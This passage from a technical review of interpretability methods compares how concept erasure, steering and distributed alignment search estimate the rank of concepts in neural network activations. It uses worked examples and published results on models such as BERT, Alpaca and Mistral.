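| Cross-covariance rank | Rank of the covariance between activations and labels | 1 | 1 |
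| Linear guarding rank | Lowest rank of a linear edit that hides the label to a stated standard | 1 | 1 |
| Iterative erasure count | Rounds of probe removal before the stopping rule applies | 1 | 2 |

The count is two for every nonzero a, although for small a the second probe may be too weak to notice in practice. A second theorem covers a concept made of r numbers. If each round removes all r of the probe's directions, the procedure removes r dimensions when a = 0 and 2r otherwise. The gap was larger in an eight-dimensional simulation with a two-dimensional concept, where removing one direction at a time took two steps in the original coordinates and all eight in coordinates that stretched some directions three times as much as others.

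To test a realistic stopping rule, Jin and colleagues used an angle, represented by its sine and cosine, in a four-dimensional space. With 4,000 samples and a = 0, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. At a = 1, it averaged 5.75 rounds, with a cap of eight. Each round removes two directions, so counting them all as distinct gives 11.5 directions in a space that has only four dimensions. The rounds can overlap because the version of the algorithm they were reproducing doesn't exclude removed directions from later probes.

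The effect also appeared in activations from V-JEPA2, a video model, with probes that detect whether a hand is touching an object. The score was the probability that the probe ranks a random touching example above a random non-touching one, so 0.5 is chance. Before any removals, the score was 0.822 in both the original coordinates and a stretched version. After ten removals, it was 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in the stretched ones.

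A concept can also remain readable after erasure when the rank is correct but the sample is small. In another simulation, the label depended on one of 1,024 coordinates, so removing that coordinate would erase the concept. When Jin and colleagues estimated the difference of means from 100 samples and removed that direction, a new linear probe still scored 0.881. With 8,000 samples, the score fell to 0.572. The remaining signal came from error in the estimated direction, but a researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the concept had many more dimensions.

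Measuring angles and lengths with the covariance of the original activations makes the count independent of the coordinates, provided that the probe's penalties change with the coordinates too. Jin and colleagues don't claim that this count is the concept's true dimension. They accept that researchers may want to study a network's own coordinates, but a count made there depends on the coordinates and the procedure as well as the concept. This is part of a wider limit on what interventions can identify.

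### The link between erasing and steering

For a binary concept, the direction that LEACE removes is the difference of means, which the previous section used as a steering vector. Call it s, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ is invertible, LEACE becomes

h − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s].

The fraction estimates how strongly the concept is present, accounting for correlations between coordinates. The edit subtracts that amount along s. If the activations have mean zero and Σ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to h − s(s·h)/|s|², the ordinary projection that removes s. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves this special case and presents it as a link between LEACE and steering, since practitioners often suppress a behaviour by projecting out its steering vector.

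The result doesn't cover adding a fixed vector. Adding αs to every activation moves both class means by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same and a probe can predict the concept as well as before. Real activations also rarely have an identity covariance matrix. Without one, projecting out s still achieves linear guardedness if the activations have mean zero, but it changes them more than necessary, as with (0, N) and (N, N) above.

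If a researcher steers with a difference of means and then erases along the same vector, both interventions have rank one because there were two groups to average. If both succeed, that is not independent evidence that the concept is one-dimensional.

Gaintseva and colleagues also replace one concept with another. Subtracting twice an activation's projection reflects the activation across the boundary between two concepts, which swaps the concepts in both directions. In the image generator SDXL, a reflection that turned horses into motorcycles also turned motorcycles into horses. The researchers' own method, MidSteer, maps only the source concept to the target, and it left requests for motorcycles almost unchanged. For a single pair of concepts, all three edits (a plain reflection, a LEACE-style reflection and MidSteer) have rank one at each layer they modify.

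MidSteer and the plain reflection also differed when the goal was to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7b-chat. At the highest strength in the main comparison, MidSteer cut the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and kept the score for unrelated concepts at about 8.5 out of 10. The plain reflection left toxicity at 0.380 and lowered the score for unrelated concepts to 3.11. As with steering vectors, edits of the same rank can have very different effects.

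### What erasure shows about use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether BERT relies on properties that probes can read from its activations, such as part of speech. They erased a property from the activations, ran the rest of the model and measured how its word predictions changed. Removing any directions may do some damage, so they compared the result with that of removing the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property was a poor indicator of how much the predictions depended on it.

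Amnesic probing relied on INLP, so it could remove far more than the property itself. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with 18 tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 18 dimensions each, or 360 of BERT's 768, and a probe could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one would. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The two methods also gave different results for where the model uses part of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did little before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Since INLP removed so many dimensions, Belrose and colleagues doubt that its effect at layer 6 comes from part of speech.

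*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) gives a further reason to distrust long runs of INLP. It compares 35 rounds of INLP, used to remove gender from word vectors, with a single projection that removes the difference of means. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well and disturbed the nearest neighbours of other words less. Most of INLP's effects appeared after linear probes could no longer detect gender. Jin and colleagues describe this finding as evidence that later rounds can act like removing random directions. INLP did score better on a test of biased word associations and on agreement with human similarity ratings, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues think it unlikely that this is because INLP removes subtler traces of gender, partly because the effects came so late.

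LEACE can erase a concept at every layer of a language model, whereas INLP would turn the output into gibberish. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models and measured prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. They also tested spectral attribute removal (SAL), which removes the same kind of subspace with an orthogonal projection that ignores correlations between coordinates.

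| Model | No erasure | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing the part-of-speech subspace from language models' activations raises their loss far more than removing a random subspace of the same rank, which Belrose and colleagues take as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. In LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the loss by 2.55 and LEACE by 1.04, although both prevent every linear probe from detecting part of speech. A researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

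Even LEACE probably does some damage unrelated to part of speech. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Pythia 12B had a higher loss than this after LEACE, although removing part-of-speech information shouldn't stop a model from using token frequencies. The later layers may be receiving activations unlike any that occur in ordinary use.

The random control is also a weak comparison. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 17 random directions contain on average 17/4,096 of the activations' variance, or about 0.4%. The part-of-speech directions may contain much more, and removing them could do more damage for that reason alone. A fairer control would remove 17 directions with the same variance as the part-of-speech directions, or directions computed from shuffled labels. Jin and colleagues included both kinds of control in their video experiments.

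Even if a better control confirmed the effect, the damage would show that the model depends on something in the erased subspace, but not how many dimensions the mechanism has. In the earlier example, where the model produces a plural verb only when two coordinates are both high, rank-one erasure removes the plural even though the mechanism uses two dimensions.

### What a linear erasure leaves behind

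The layers after an erasure are nonlinear, so they may use information that no linear probe can detect. In the previous section's example, activations lie at (1, 0) or (−1, 0) with the concept and at (0, 0) without it, so the class means are equal and LEACE removes nothing. A later layer could still recover the concept by adding the outputs of two neurons, max(0, h₁) + max(0, −h₁), which gives 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. So if behaviour survives a linear erasure, the model may still be using the concept.

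Nonlinear probes can still recover a lot after linear erasure. After the 35 rounds of INLP that reduced linear accuracy on gender to 49.3%, a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Saillenfest and Lemberger found even higher accuracy with nonlinear probes after LEACE and developed a stronger erasure method called LEOPARD. It searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of activations, not just the mean, the same for every class. It compares distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only when two distributions are identical. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep. The version that worked best for a given rank applies a form of LEACE first.

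The table shows the accuracy of neural network probes, with the number of dimensions removed in brackets. The tweets are labeled as African-American or Standard American English, and these labels serve as the race labels in the dataset.

| Data and concept | Chance | No erasure | After LEACE | After LEOPARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words, gender | 50% | 100% | 96.3% (2 of 300) | 51.8% (175 of 300) |
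| BERT biographies, gender | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% (1 of 768) | 55.9% (618 of 768) |
| Tweets, race | 50% | 88.0% | 84.5% (1 of 300) | 57.2% (285 of 300) |

One dimension is again enough to read the gender labels in GloVe because, as in the INLP experiment, they come from each word's position along a single gender direction. Hiding them from a neural network is much harder, because it requires removing everything statistically related to that position. So we can't conclude that gender takes 175 dimensions in GloVe and 618 in BERT.

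The number of dimensions that must be removed also depends on the algorithm. Without the initial LEACE step, LEOPARD had to remove about 275 GloVe dimensions to bring accuracy down to 51%. There is no clear point at which the concept disappears. In the biographies, accuracy fell steadily from 93.7% with 700 dimensions left to 79.7% with 500, 63.1% with 300 and 55.9% with 150, so any cutoff depends on how much leakage one accepts.

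Removing so many dimensions also destroys other information. With 150 dimensions left, the accuracy of predicting a person's profession from the BERT activations fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. If a language model's behaviour changed after an erasure of this size, it would be hard to attribute the change to the loss of gender information.

### Leakage within groups

Linear guardedness holds on average over a whole dataset, so a concept may still be linearly readable within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned of this in 2020, using the example of a set of biographies from which no linear probe can predict gender overall, but one can predict it among the nurses alone.

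*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this leakage is often unavoidable. Suppose that 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses and the rest are surgeons. Suppose also that, after gender erasure, one coordinate still averages 1 point higher for nurses than for surgeons of the same gender. Nurses then raise the women's average by 0.8 points and the men's by 0.2. Linear guardedness requires women and men to have equal averages, so male nurses must score 0.6 points higher on average than female nurses, and male surgeons 0.6 points higher than female surgeons. Anyone who knows a person's profession can then use the coordinate to predict their gender.

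When a task label and a concept are associated, an erasure generally can't hide the concept from linear probes both overall and within each task group while also keeping the average difference between the groups. Even when task and concept are unrelated, linear probes may still detect the concept within groups after LEACE, because LEACE removes only one direction for a binary concept and the concept may shift the activations in a different direction in each group.

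He and colleagues tested this on face images with 85 pairs of attributes, and leakage within groups persisted after LEACE in all four image models. They also studied chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to hide was a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure might have seemed to work, because predicting the tube from the activations did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone.

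He and colleagues' alternative, TC-LEACE, works separately within each task group, removing the difference in means between images with and without the concept. With two groups, this takes up to two dimensions for the same binary concept. On the X-rays, it restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear probes had lost under LEACE. Leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's level, so the main benefit was to diagnostic accuracy. The guarantee covers only linear probes on the data used to fit the erasure, but they also tested neural networks on new images.

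The same problem affects erasure experiments on language models. When gender and profession are associated, the difference between the mean activations for women and men contains part of the difference between nurses and surgeons. Erasing "gender" may then damage a model's predictions by removing information about profession. Erasing gender within each profession would avoid much of this confusion, but the rank of the erased subspace could rise with the number of professions the researcher distinguishes.

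## What swapping a subspace between inputs shows about dimension

Swapping is a more specific test than adding or erasing, because a successful swap must produce the answer that would follow if one variable took its value from another input and everything else stayed the same. Researchers usually use distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a subspace of a rank k that they choose. A high score gives only an upper bound on the rank needed, and in several well-known experiments k was in the hundreds for a variable with only two values.

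### How distributed alignment search works

DAS starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm that a network implements. Take the network from the first section, which has two hidden units and outputs "true" when both of its inputs are 1. The hypothesised algorithm stores the first input in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, then checks that both are 1. Testing V₁ takes six steps:

1. Choose a base input and a source input, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0). The network outputs "false" for both.
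2. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base if V₁ had its value from the source. V₁ becomes 1 and V₂ is still 1, so the answer is "true".
3. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations, which are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.94, 0.34) for the source.
4. Rotate both activations. If the axes turn by 20 degrees, the activations become (0, 1) and (1, 0).
5. Copy the first k coordinates of the source into the base. With k = 1 this gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28).
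6. Let the network finish. The sum is 1.88, which exceeds the threshold of 1.8, so the output is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

Nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS repeats these steps over many pairs and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, while the network's weights stay fixed. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output after the swap and the algorithm's answer. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own coordinates, and some training examples swap two variables at once, each from a different source.

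The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The small network has only 16 combinations of base and source inputs, so its IIA is easy to work out by hand.

| What the swap copies from the source | Correct out of 16 | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0.75 |
| The whole activation | 12 | 0.75 |
| The first hidden unit | 15 | 0.94 |
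| The first coordinate after a 20-degree rotation | 16 | 1.00 |

Leaving the activations unchanged scores 0.75, because most swaps of V₁ don't change the right answer. Swapping the first hidden unit scores 0.94 even though that unit mixes the two inputs, and it fails only on the first section's counterexample. An IIA therefore means little without a baseline for the same pairs. Even a perfect score doesn't identify a single direction, because in this network any direction between about 14 and 23 degrees from the first axis gets all 16 pairs right.

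The training loss and the IIA can also favour different directions. If we treat the network's output minus 1.8 as the log-odds of "true", the cross-entropy over the 16 pairs is lowest at about 10 degrees, where the IIA is 0.94. The network's margins are so small that improving easy pairs lowers the loss more than getting the last pair right. A search that ends below perfect IIA may therefore have minimised its loss but missed a subspace of the same rank with a higher IIA.

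*RAVEL* (2024) and *MIB* (2025), two benchmarks of interpretability methods, also treat the subspace's dimension k as a setting and save computation by learning only the k directions that the swap uses.

### Two equality relations in a layer of 16 units

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on networks they had trained to compare pairs of objects. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, each a random vector, and the correct output is "true" when the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) are both equal or both unequal. The natural algorithm computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the results. The table gives the IIA at the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, where chance is about 0.5.

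| Hypothesis | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Left equality relation only | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

One dimension per relation gives most of the effect and two give nearly all of it: r* is at most 1 for a threshold of 0.85, at most 2 for 0.95 and at most 8 for 0.99. The perfect score at k = 8 shows that the layer splits into two halves that later layers process separately. It isn't evidence of a low-rank subspace, because each relation gets eight dimensions and the two together fill the layer. The split is still a substantial finding about how the network is organised, and a brute-force search over groups of neurons, which reached only 0.60, did not find it.

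The second row shows that DAS can miss the best subspace. The search for both relations at k = 8 had an overall score of 1.00, so the subspace it found for the left relation worked almost perfectly. The search for the left relation alone could have found the same subspace, but the best of its three runs scored 0.90. A low score at a given rank can therefore mean that the search failed to find a good subspace, even in a layer of 16 units.

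In this network, no hypothesis scored above 0.57 at the second layer. The network may already have combined the two relations by then, leaving no separate variable to swap. A variable can exist at one layer and not at another, and its rank can also change between layers.

The scores in the table come from the training pairs, so overfitting could inflate them. This matters little for the small network, because the subspace for a single relation has at most 64 free parameters (k(n − k) for rank k in n dimensions) and the training set had 640,000 pairs. It matters more for the language model that Geiger and colleagues tested next.

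### An entailment subspace made of two words

The second experiment used BERT, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. A negation in both sentences reverses the relation. The hypothesised algorithm has one yes/no variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails its counterpart in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation.

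The entailment variable alone scored 1.00 at layer 9 with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. With both variables, the scores were 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00, the last using 512 of the 768 dimensions. These scores also come from the training pairs. A rank-64 subspace in this layer has about 45,000 free parameters, and Geiger and colleagues trained the entailment-only version on 10,000 examples, so some overfitting is possible.

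To see what the entailment subspace contained, Geiger and colleagues then froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace, looking for half of its dimensions that behaved like the identity of a single word. This worked, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98, and they concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a "data structure" holding two words. The same test on the equality network scored 0.50 to 0.51, which is chance, so its equality subspace didn't break down into the objects the network compared.

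A subspace that stores two words can pass a test for the relation between them. Suppose layer 9 stores "taxi" and "car" and a later layer computes whether one entails the other. If we swap in both words from the source input, the later layer computes the source's relation, and every output matches the algorithm's prediction. The same holds for any variable that a network computes from other values, as long as the subspace can hold all those values and later layers use them only to compute that variable.

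A subspace of only one or two dimensions would have made this explanation less likely, since it could hardly store two words from a large vocabulary in a form that later layers can use. The smallest subspace tested had 64 dimensions, and 32 dimensions per word is plenty. A successful swap at rank one would have been much stronger evidence for a variable that records only entailment.

The decomposition may not capture word identity. The test scored only the entailment label, and every replacement word was either more general or more specific than the word it was paired with, so a subspace that stored only how general each word is would also have passed. Testing the subspace on an output that differs from word to word would show whether it identifies the word.

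### How Boundless DAS learns the width

Trying every rank is impractical in a large language model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate i gets a weight mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the swap mixes the two inputs:

new coordinate = (1 − mᵢ) × base + mᵢ × source.

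For a variable whose coordinates start at the first one, the weight is

mᵢ = σ(i/β) · σ((b − i)/β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The boundary b is the width, and gradient descent can adjust it because the weights change smoothly with b. The temperature β controls how gradually the weights change at the edges. Wu and colleagues lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training, which left almost every weight close to 0 or 1, and then rounded the weights.

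Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional activations. They prompted the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 2.50 and 7.50 dollars. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms that would solve the task, at seven layers and many positions in the prompt, and took the highest IIA for each. For the baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

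| Hypothesised variable | Highest IIA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Two variables, one for each bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds as a single interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two hypotheses are clearly better, and accounting for the baselines widens the gap. Wu and colleagues also trained the subspace for the lower bound with a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and the IIA stayed at about 0.95 when they tested it with a range of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. This supports the view that the subspace stores the result of a comparison, since a record of whether the price exceeds 5.49 dollars would not help with the new range.

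In the successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the representation space, or about 200 to 400 of the 4,096 dimensions. In the plot behind these percentages, 1 on the axis stands for half of the representation, because two variables of equal width can each have at most half. If Wu and colleagues read 5–10% directly off that axis, the true range is about 100 to 200 dimensions. Either range is far more than a yes/no variable would seem to need.

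It is also unclear how strongly the training favoured narrow subspaces. The printed loss is cross-entropy with no penalty for width, yet the widths shrank during training, reaching zero at unsuccessful locations. Cross-entropy alone could cause this, since each unnecessary coordinate may bring in irrelevant information from the source prompt and spoil the answer. A width penalty in the training code that the printed formula omits would also explain the shrinking.

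### Why a yes/no variable received hundreds of dimensions

The simplest explanation is that most of the dimensions were unnecessary. If later layers read the result of the comparison along one direction and ignore 300 others, a subspace containing all 301 would score exactly as well as the one direction, so minimizing cross-entropy would not remove the other 300. The training curves fit this explanation, because the IIA levelled off early and stayed stable as the width continued to fall. The wider subspaces had therefore contained dimensions that the swap didn't need. Training stopped after three epochs, and more training might have produced even narrower subspaces.

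The temperature schedule may also have favoured wide subspaces. At the starting temperature of 50, a band 100 coordinates wide has a weight of only about 0.53 at its centre, so the swap moves the central coordinate barely halfway to the source. In a band 400 wide, the central weight is 0.96. A single direction that would be enough on its own therefore can't have its full effect early in training unless the band around it is wide. Later, when the temperature is low, changing the boundary affects only the coordinates right next to it. If swapping those does no harm, the cross-entropy stops moving the boundary.

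The subspace might also hold information that goes into the comparison, as it did for entailment. One of Wu and colleagues' examples counts against the most obvious possibility, that the subspace simply carries the price. The base prompt gives a range of 2.50 to 7.50 dollars and a price of 1.50, while the source gives a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. Swapping "above the lower bound" should make the answer yes, because the base price is still below its upper bound. Swapping the price itself would make the answer no, since 9.50 is above 7.50. A subspace that simply carried the price would therefore fail on pairs like this one, which would lower its IIA. But a wide subspace could carry the result of the comparison along with much else, and Wu and colleagues did not try to decompose the one they found.

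Finally, a network may really use several dimensions for a yes/no variable at an intermediate stage. For example, to check whether two vectors of four numbers are equal, it could use two units for each position, one for positive and one for negative differences. All eight units are zero when the vectors are equal, but which units are active when they are unequal depends on how the vectors differ. A single direction is enough if later layers just add up the eight units, but if they combine the units in several ways, no single direction controls everything they do with the answer.

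The Alpaca subspaces didn't succeed just because they were large. Replacing the learned rotation with a random one, while keeping the learned width, lowered the IIA for the two-variable hypothesis at one of the best locations from 0.83 to 0.53. Running ordinary DAS at the same location over a range of small ranks, as Cho and colleagues did for correct and incorrect answers, would show how many of the several hundred dimensions matter.

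### Ranks and penalties in later work

When a low-rank swap works, it may be because the task has few possible answers rather than because the model represents the concept in few dimensions. A language model scores each candidate token roughly by the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token. The log-odds between two answers therefore depend on the activation along one direction, the difference between the answers' vectors. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, just before the output, the log-odds rise fastest along almost exactly the same direction for every pair of inputs if the task has only two answers and the model doesn't cap its scores. A swap at that point needs only that direction, however many dimensions the model uses to represent the concept. If a task had twenty possible answers, the differences between their vectors could span up to 19 dimensions. Similarly, the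 number of labels limits the rank of the erasure in LEACE.

Most experiments compare only a few ranks, often none of them small. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) used DAS with 16 and 32 dimensions in seven language models. It reported a 16-dimensional subspace for four models and a 32-dimensional one for the other three, with IIA between 0.64 and 0.84. These scores don't show whether one or two dimensions would do as well, or whether the models with lower scores needed more than 32.

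*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) comes closer to a minimum by adding an explicit width penalty to Boundless DAS. The variable was whether an input belonged to a low or a high frequency band. Every model reached an IIA of 1.0, with about 29 of 512 dimensions in Pythia-70m and about 12 of 2,048 in Pythia-1.4b. The widths for low-to-high and high-to-low swaps differed by at most four dimensions, so the estimates are fairly stable. They are still upper bounds, because the final width depends on the penalty's strength and the length of training (500 steps), and a stronger penalty might reduce the 12 dimensions further without any loss of accuracy. The task and models differ from the Alpaca experiment, so these results don't show how many of Alpaca's several hundred dimensions a penalty would have removed.

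Other methods find much larger subspaces. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a subspace that different contexts share, using statistical correlations instead of training on the effect of a swap. A permutation test set its rank at 1,180 in Llama-3.1 70B. Patching the subspace into corrupted prompts restored more of the model's performance as the rank rose, and consistently restored more than patching a random subspace of the same size. The subspace clearly affects performance, but its rank isn't a count of the dimensions the model uses, because a method that doesn't train on the output can spread the useful part of a signal over many directions, where DAS might gather it into a few.

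### When the reported size describes the method

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to find the subspace for any attribute a user describes in words, such as the country a city is in. This network chooses which tokens to intervene on and which directions to swap. In Llama3-8B, they tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096 and settled on 128.

The construction makes it hard to read 128 as the size of an attribute. HyperDAS starts from one fixed 128-dimensional subspace and adapts it to each attribute by reflecting it:

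H = I − 2vvᵀ/|v|²,

where the second network computes v from the description. A reflection leaves every direction at right angles to v unchanged, and at least 127 dimensions of the starting subspace are at right angles to v. Each attribute's subspace therefore differs from the starting one in at most one dimension, and the subspaces for any two attributes share at least 126 of their 128 dimensions. If HyperDAS changes one attribute and leaves another alone, the difference must come from the few dimensions that vary or from the choice of tokens. The shared dimensions can't be specific to either attribute.

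Boundless DAS produces a width for each variable, but papers don't always report it. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied how language models choose between "he", "she" and "they" for a person already mentioned in a text. They tested three mechanisms. The model may recall the pronoun the text used for that person (group binding), repeat the most recent pronoun (recency), or pick the one that fits a stereotype about the person's occupation. In six models, the best IIA for each mechanism in a search over layers ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. Trinley and colleagues give no widths, so these results don't show whether any of the mechanisms is low-rank.

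Trinley and colleagues tested whether the three subspaces are distinct. They froze the rotation for each mechanism and measured its IIA on three datasets, each built to isolate one mechanism. The recency rotation was the most distinct. In Gemma-9B, it scored 0.99 on its own dataset and 0.00 on the stereotype dataset. The scores of the group-binding and stereotype rotations tended to rise and fall together, and they describe the two as one overlapping subspace. The group-binding rotation didn't score highest of the three on its own dataset in any of the six models. Three successful searches can therefore find fewer than three separate subspaces, especially when the subspaces are wide enough to hold the same information.

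### A number in one dimension

A variable with many values doesn't necessarily need more dimensions than a yes/no variable. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) studied small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state forward. The networks were trained to read between 1 and 20 tokens followed by a trigger, then produce the same number of tokens and stop. The hypothesised algorithm keeps a count that goes up before the trigger and down after it, and stops at zero. A swap counted as a success only if the network got every later token determined by the count right.

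Grant and colleagues also extended DAS. An ordinary swap changes the activation along the same directions that it reads from. Their linear version replaces the rotation with any invertible linear map from a broad family, so a one-dimensional swap can read along r and write along a different direction u:

h_base + u · r·(h_source − h_base), with r·u = 1.

This can lower the rank. In the erasure example, where the activation is (S + N, N), LEACE used the same method to remove S, and the linear version can replace S in one dimension without affecting N. An ordinary one-dimensional swap can't do this for every pair of inputs, because S enters the activation along one direction and is measured along a different one.

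The table gives the IIA for the count in two kinds of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM. The tokens before and after the trigger were different in one version of the task and the same in the other. For the wider subspaces, Grant and colleagues tried 16 and 64 dimensions and kept the better result.

| Network and task | Ordinary swap, 16 or 64 dimensions | Linear version, 16 or 64 dimensions | Linear version, 1 dimension |
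|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different tokens | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| GRU, same token | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, different tokens | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, same token | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

With different tokens, one dimension captures most of the count in both networks. A plot of the GRU's states fits this result. The states move along a line as the count goes up and back along a parallel line as it goes down. Grant and colleagues report that the number of dimensions had little effect in an initial search, but this doesn't hold for the linear version at rank one, where the GRU that saw the same token throughout dropped from 0.99 to 0.68.

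The choice of map mattered even more for that GRU. With at least 16 dimensions, the ordinary swap scored 0.37 and the linear version 0.99, so a researcher using only ordinary swaps might have concluded that the network had no count. But the linear version also scored at least 0.92 at these ranks for a different algorithm that keeps one count before the trigger and another after it. The difference between those two counts is the single count of the first algorithm, so a flexible linear map can often convert one description into the other. Grant and colleagues therefore treat a high score from the linear version as weaker evidence about which algorithm a network uses.

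## Concepts that take more than one dimension

Some researchers first measure the shape of a representation and then intervene along it. They have found circles for days and months, a helix for numbers and a curve for character counts. Each shape takes more than one dimension, so not every concept is a single direction. But where researchers have measured the number of dimensions, it is usually small, which is consistent with the claim that concepts occupy low-rank subspaces. The clearest exception is in very small recurrent networks.

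### Why a circle takes two dimensions

Suppose a network places the seven days at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, and later layers pick the nearest day.

| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
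| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The angle alone specifies the day, so the circle has one degree of freedom. But the smallest flat space that contains all seven points is a plane, so the linear rank is two.

Copying coordinates from one day of the week to another shows that a single dimension is not enough. There are 42 ways to replace one day with a different one. Copying both coordinates gives the right day every time, but copying the coordinate along a single direction gives it in at most 15 cases, whichever direction one chooses. For example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so copying only that coordinate from one to the other changes nothing.

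A single direction can still contain all the information about the day. Along a direction 4 degrees from the first axis, each day has a different value, so a lookup table could recover the day from that one number. But the values are out of calendar order (Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday). The rank-one swap fails because later layers respond to the angle, which depends on both coordinates.

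Steering vectors have a similar problem. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is still nearest to Thursday. The seven steps from each day to the next average to exactly zero, so a difference of means for "one day later" would give no direction to steer along. Rotating the plane by 51.4 degrees does move every day forward by one.

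### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary directions and looked for groups whose activations can't be split into simpler parts. A circle can't be split because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

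One test of whether models use the circles was to ask them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing. A clear shape in the activations therefore doesn't show that a model can compute with it.

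Engels and colleagues took the activation at the word for the day or month and reduced it to its top five principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). They fitted a plane in which the days or months form a circle, moved the activation to the point for a different day, and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this had almost the same effect on the answer as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was then 2.58 higher than the old answer's on average. With a plane taken directly from the sparse autoencoder, the difference was 2.01.

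The two-dimensional edit usually worked better than copying all five principal components, probably because the five-component swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, and that part could still contain information about the old day. The better result isn't evidence for the circle, because the plane lies inside those five components and can't contain more information than they do.

Another experiment by Engels and colleagues gives better evidence that both dimensions matter. They moved the activation to a grid of positions in the plane, including many that no ordinary prompt produces, and recorded Mistral's top answer at each one. The answer depended on the angle around the plane's centre, so the answers formed wedges. If only one direction had affected the answer, they would have formed parallel stripes.

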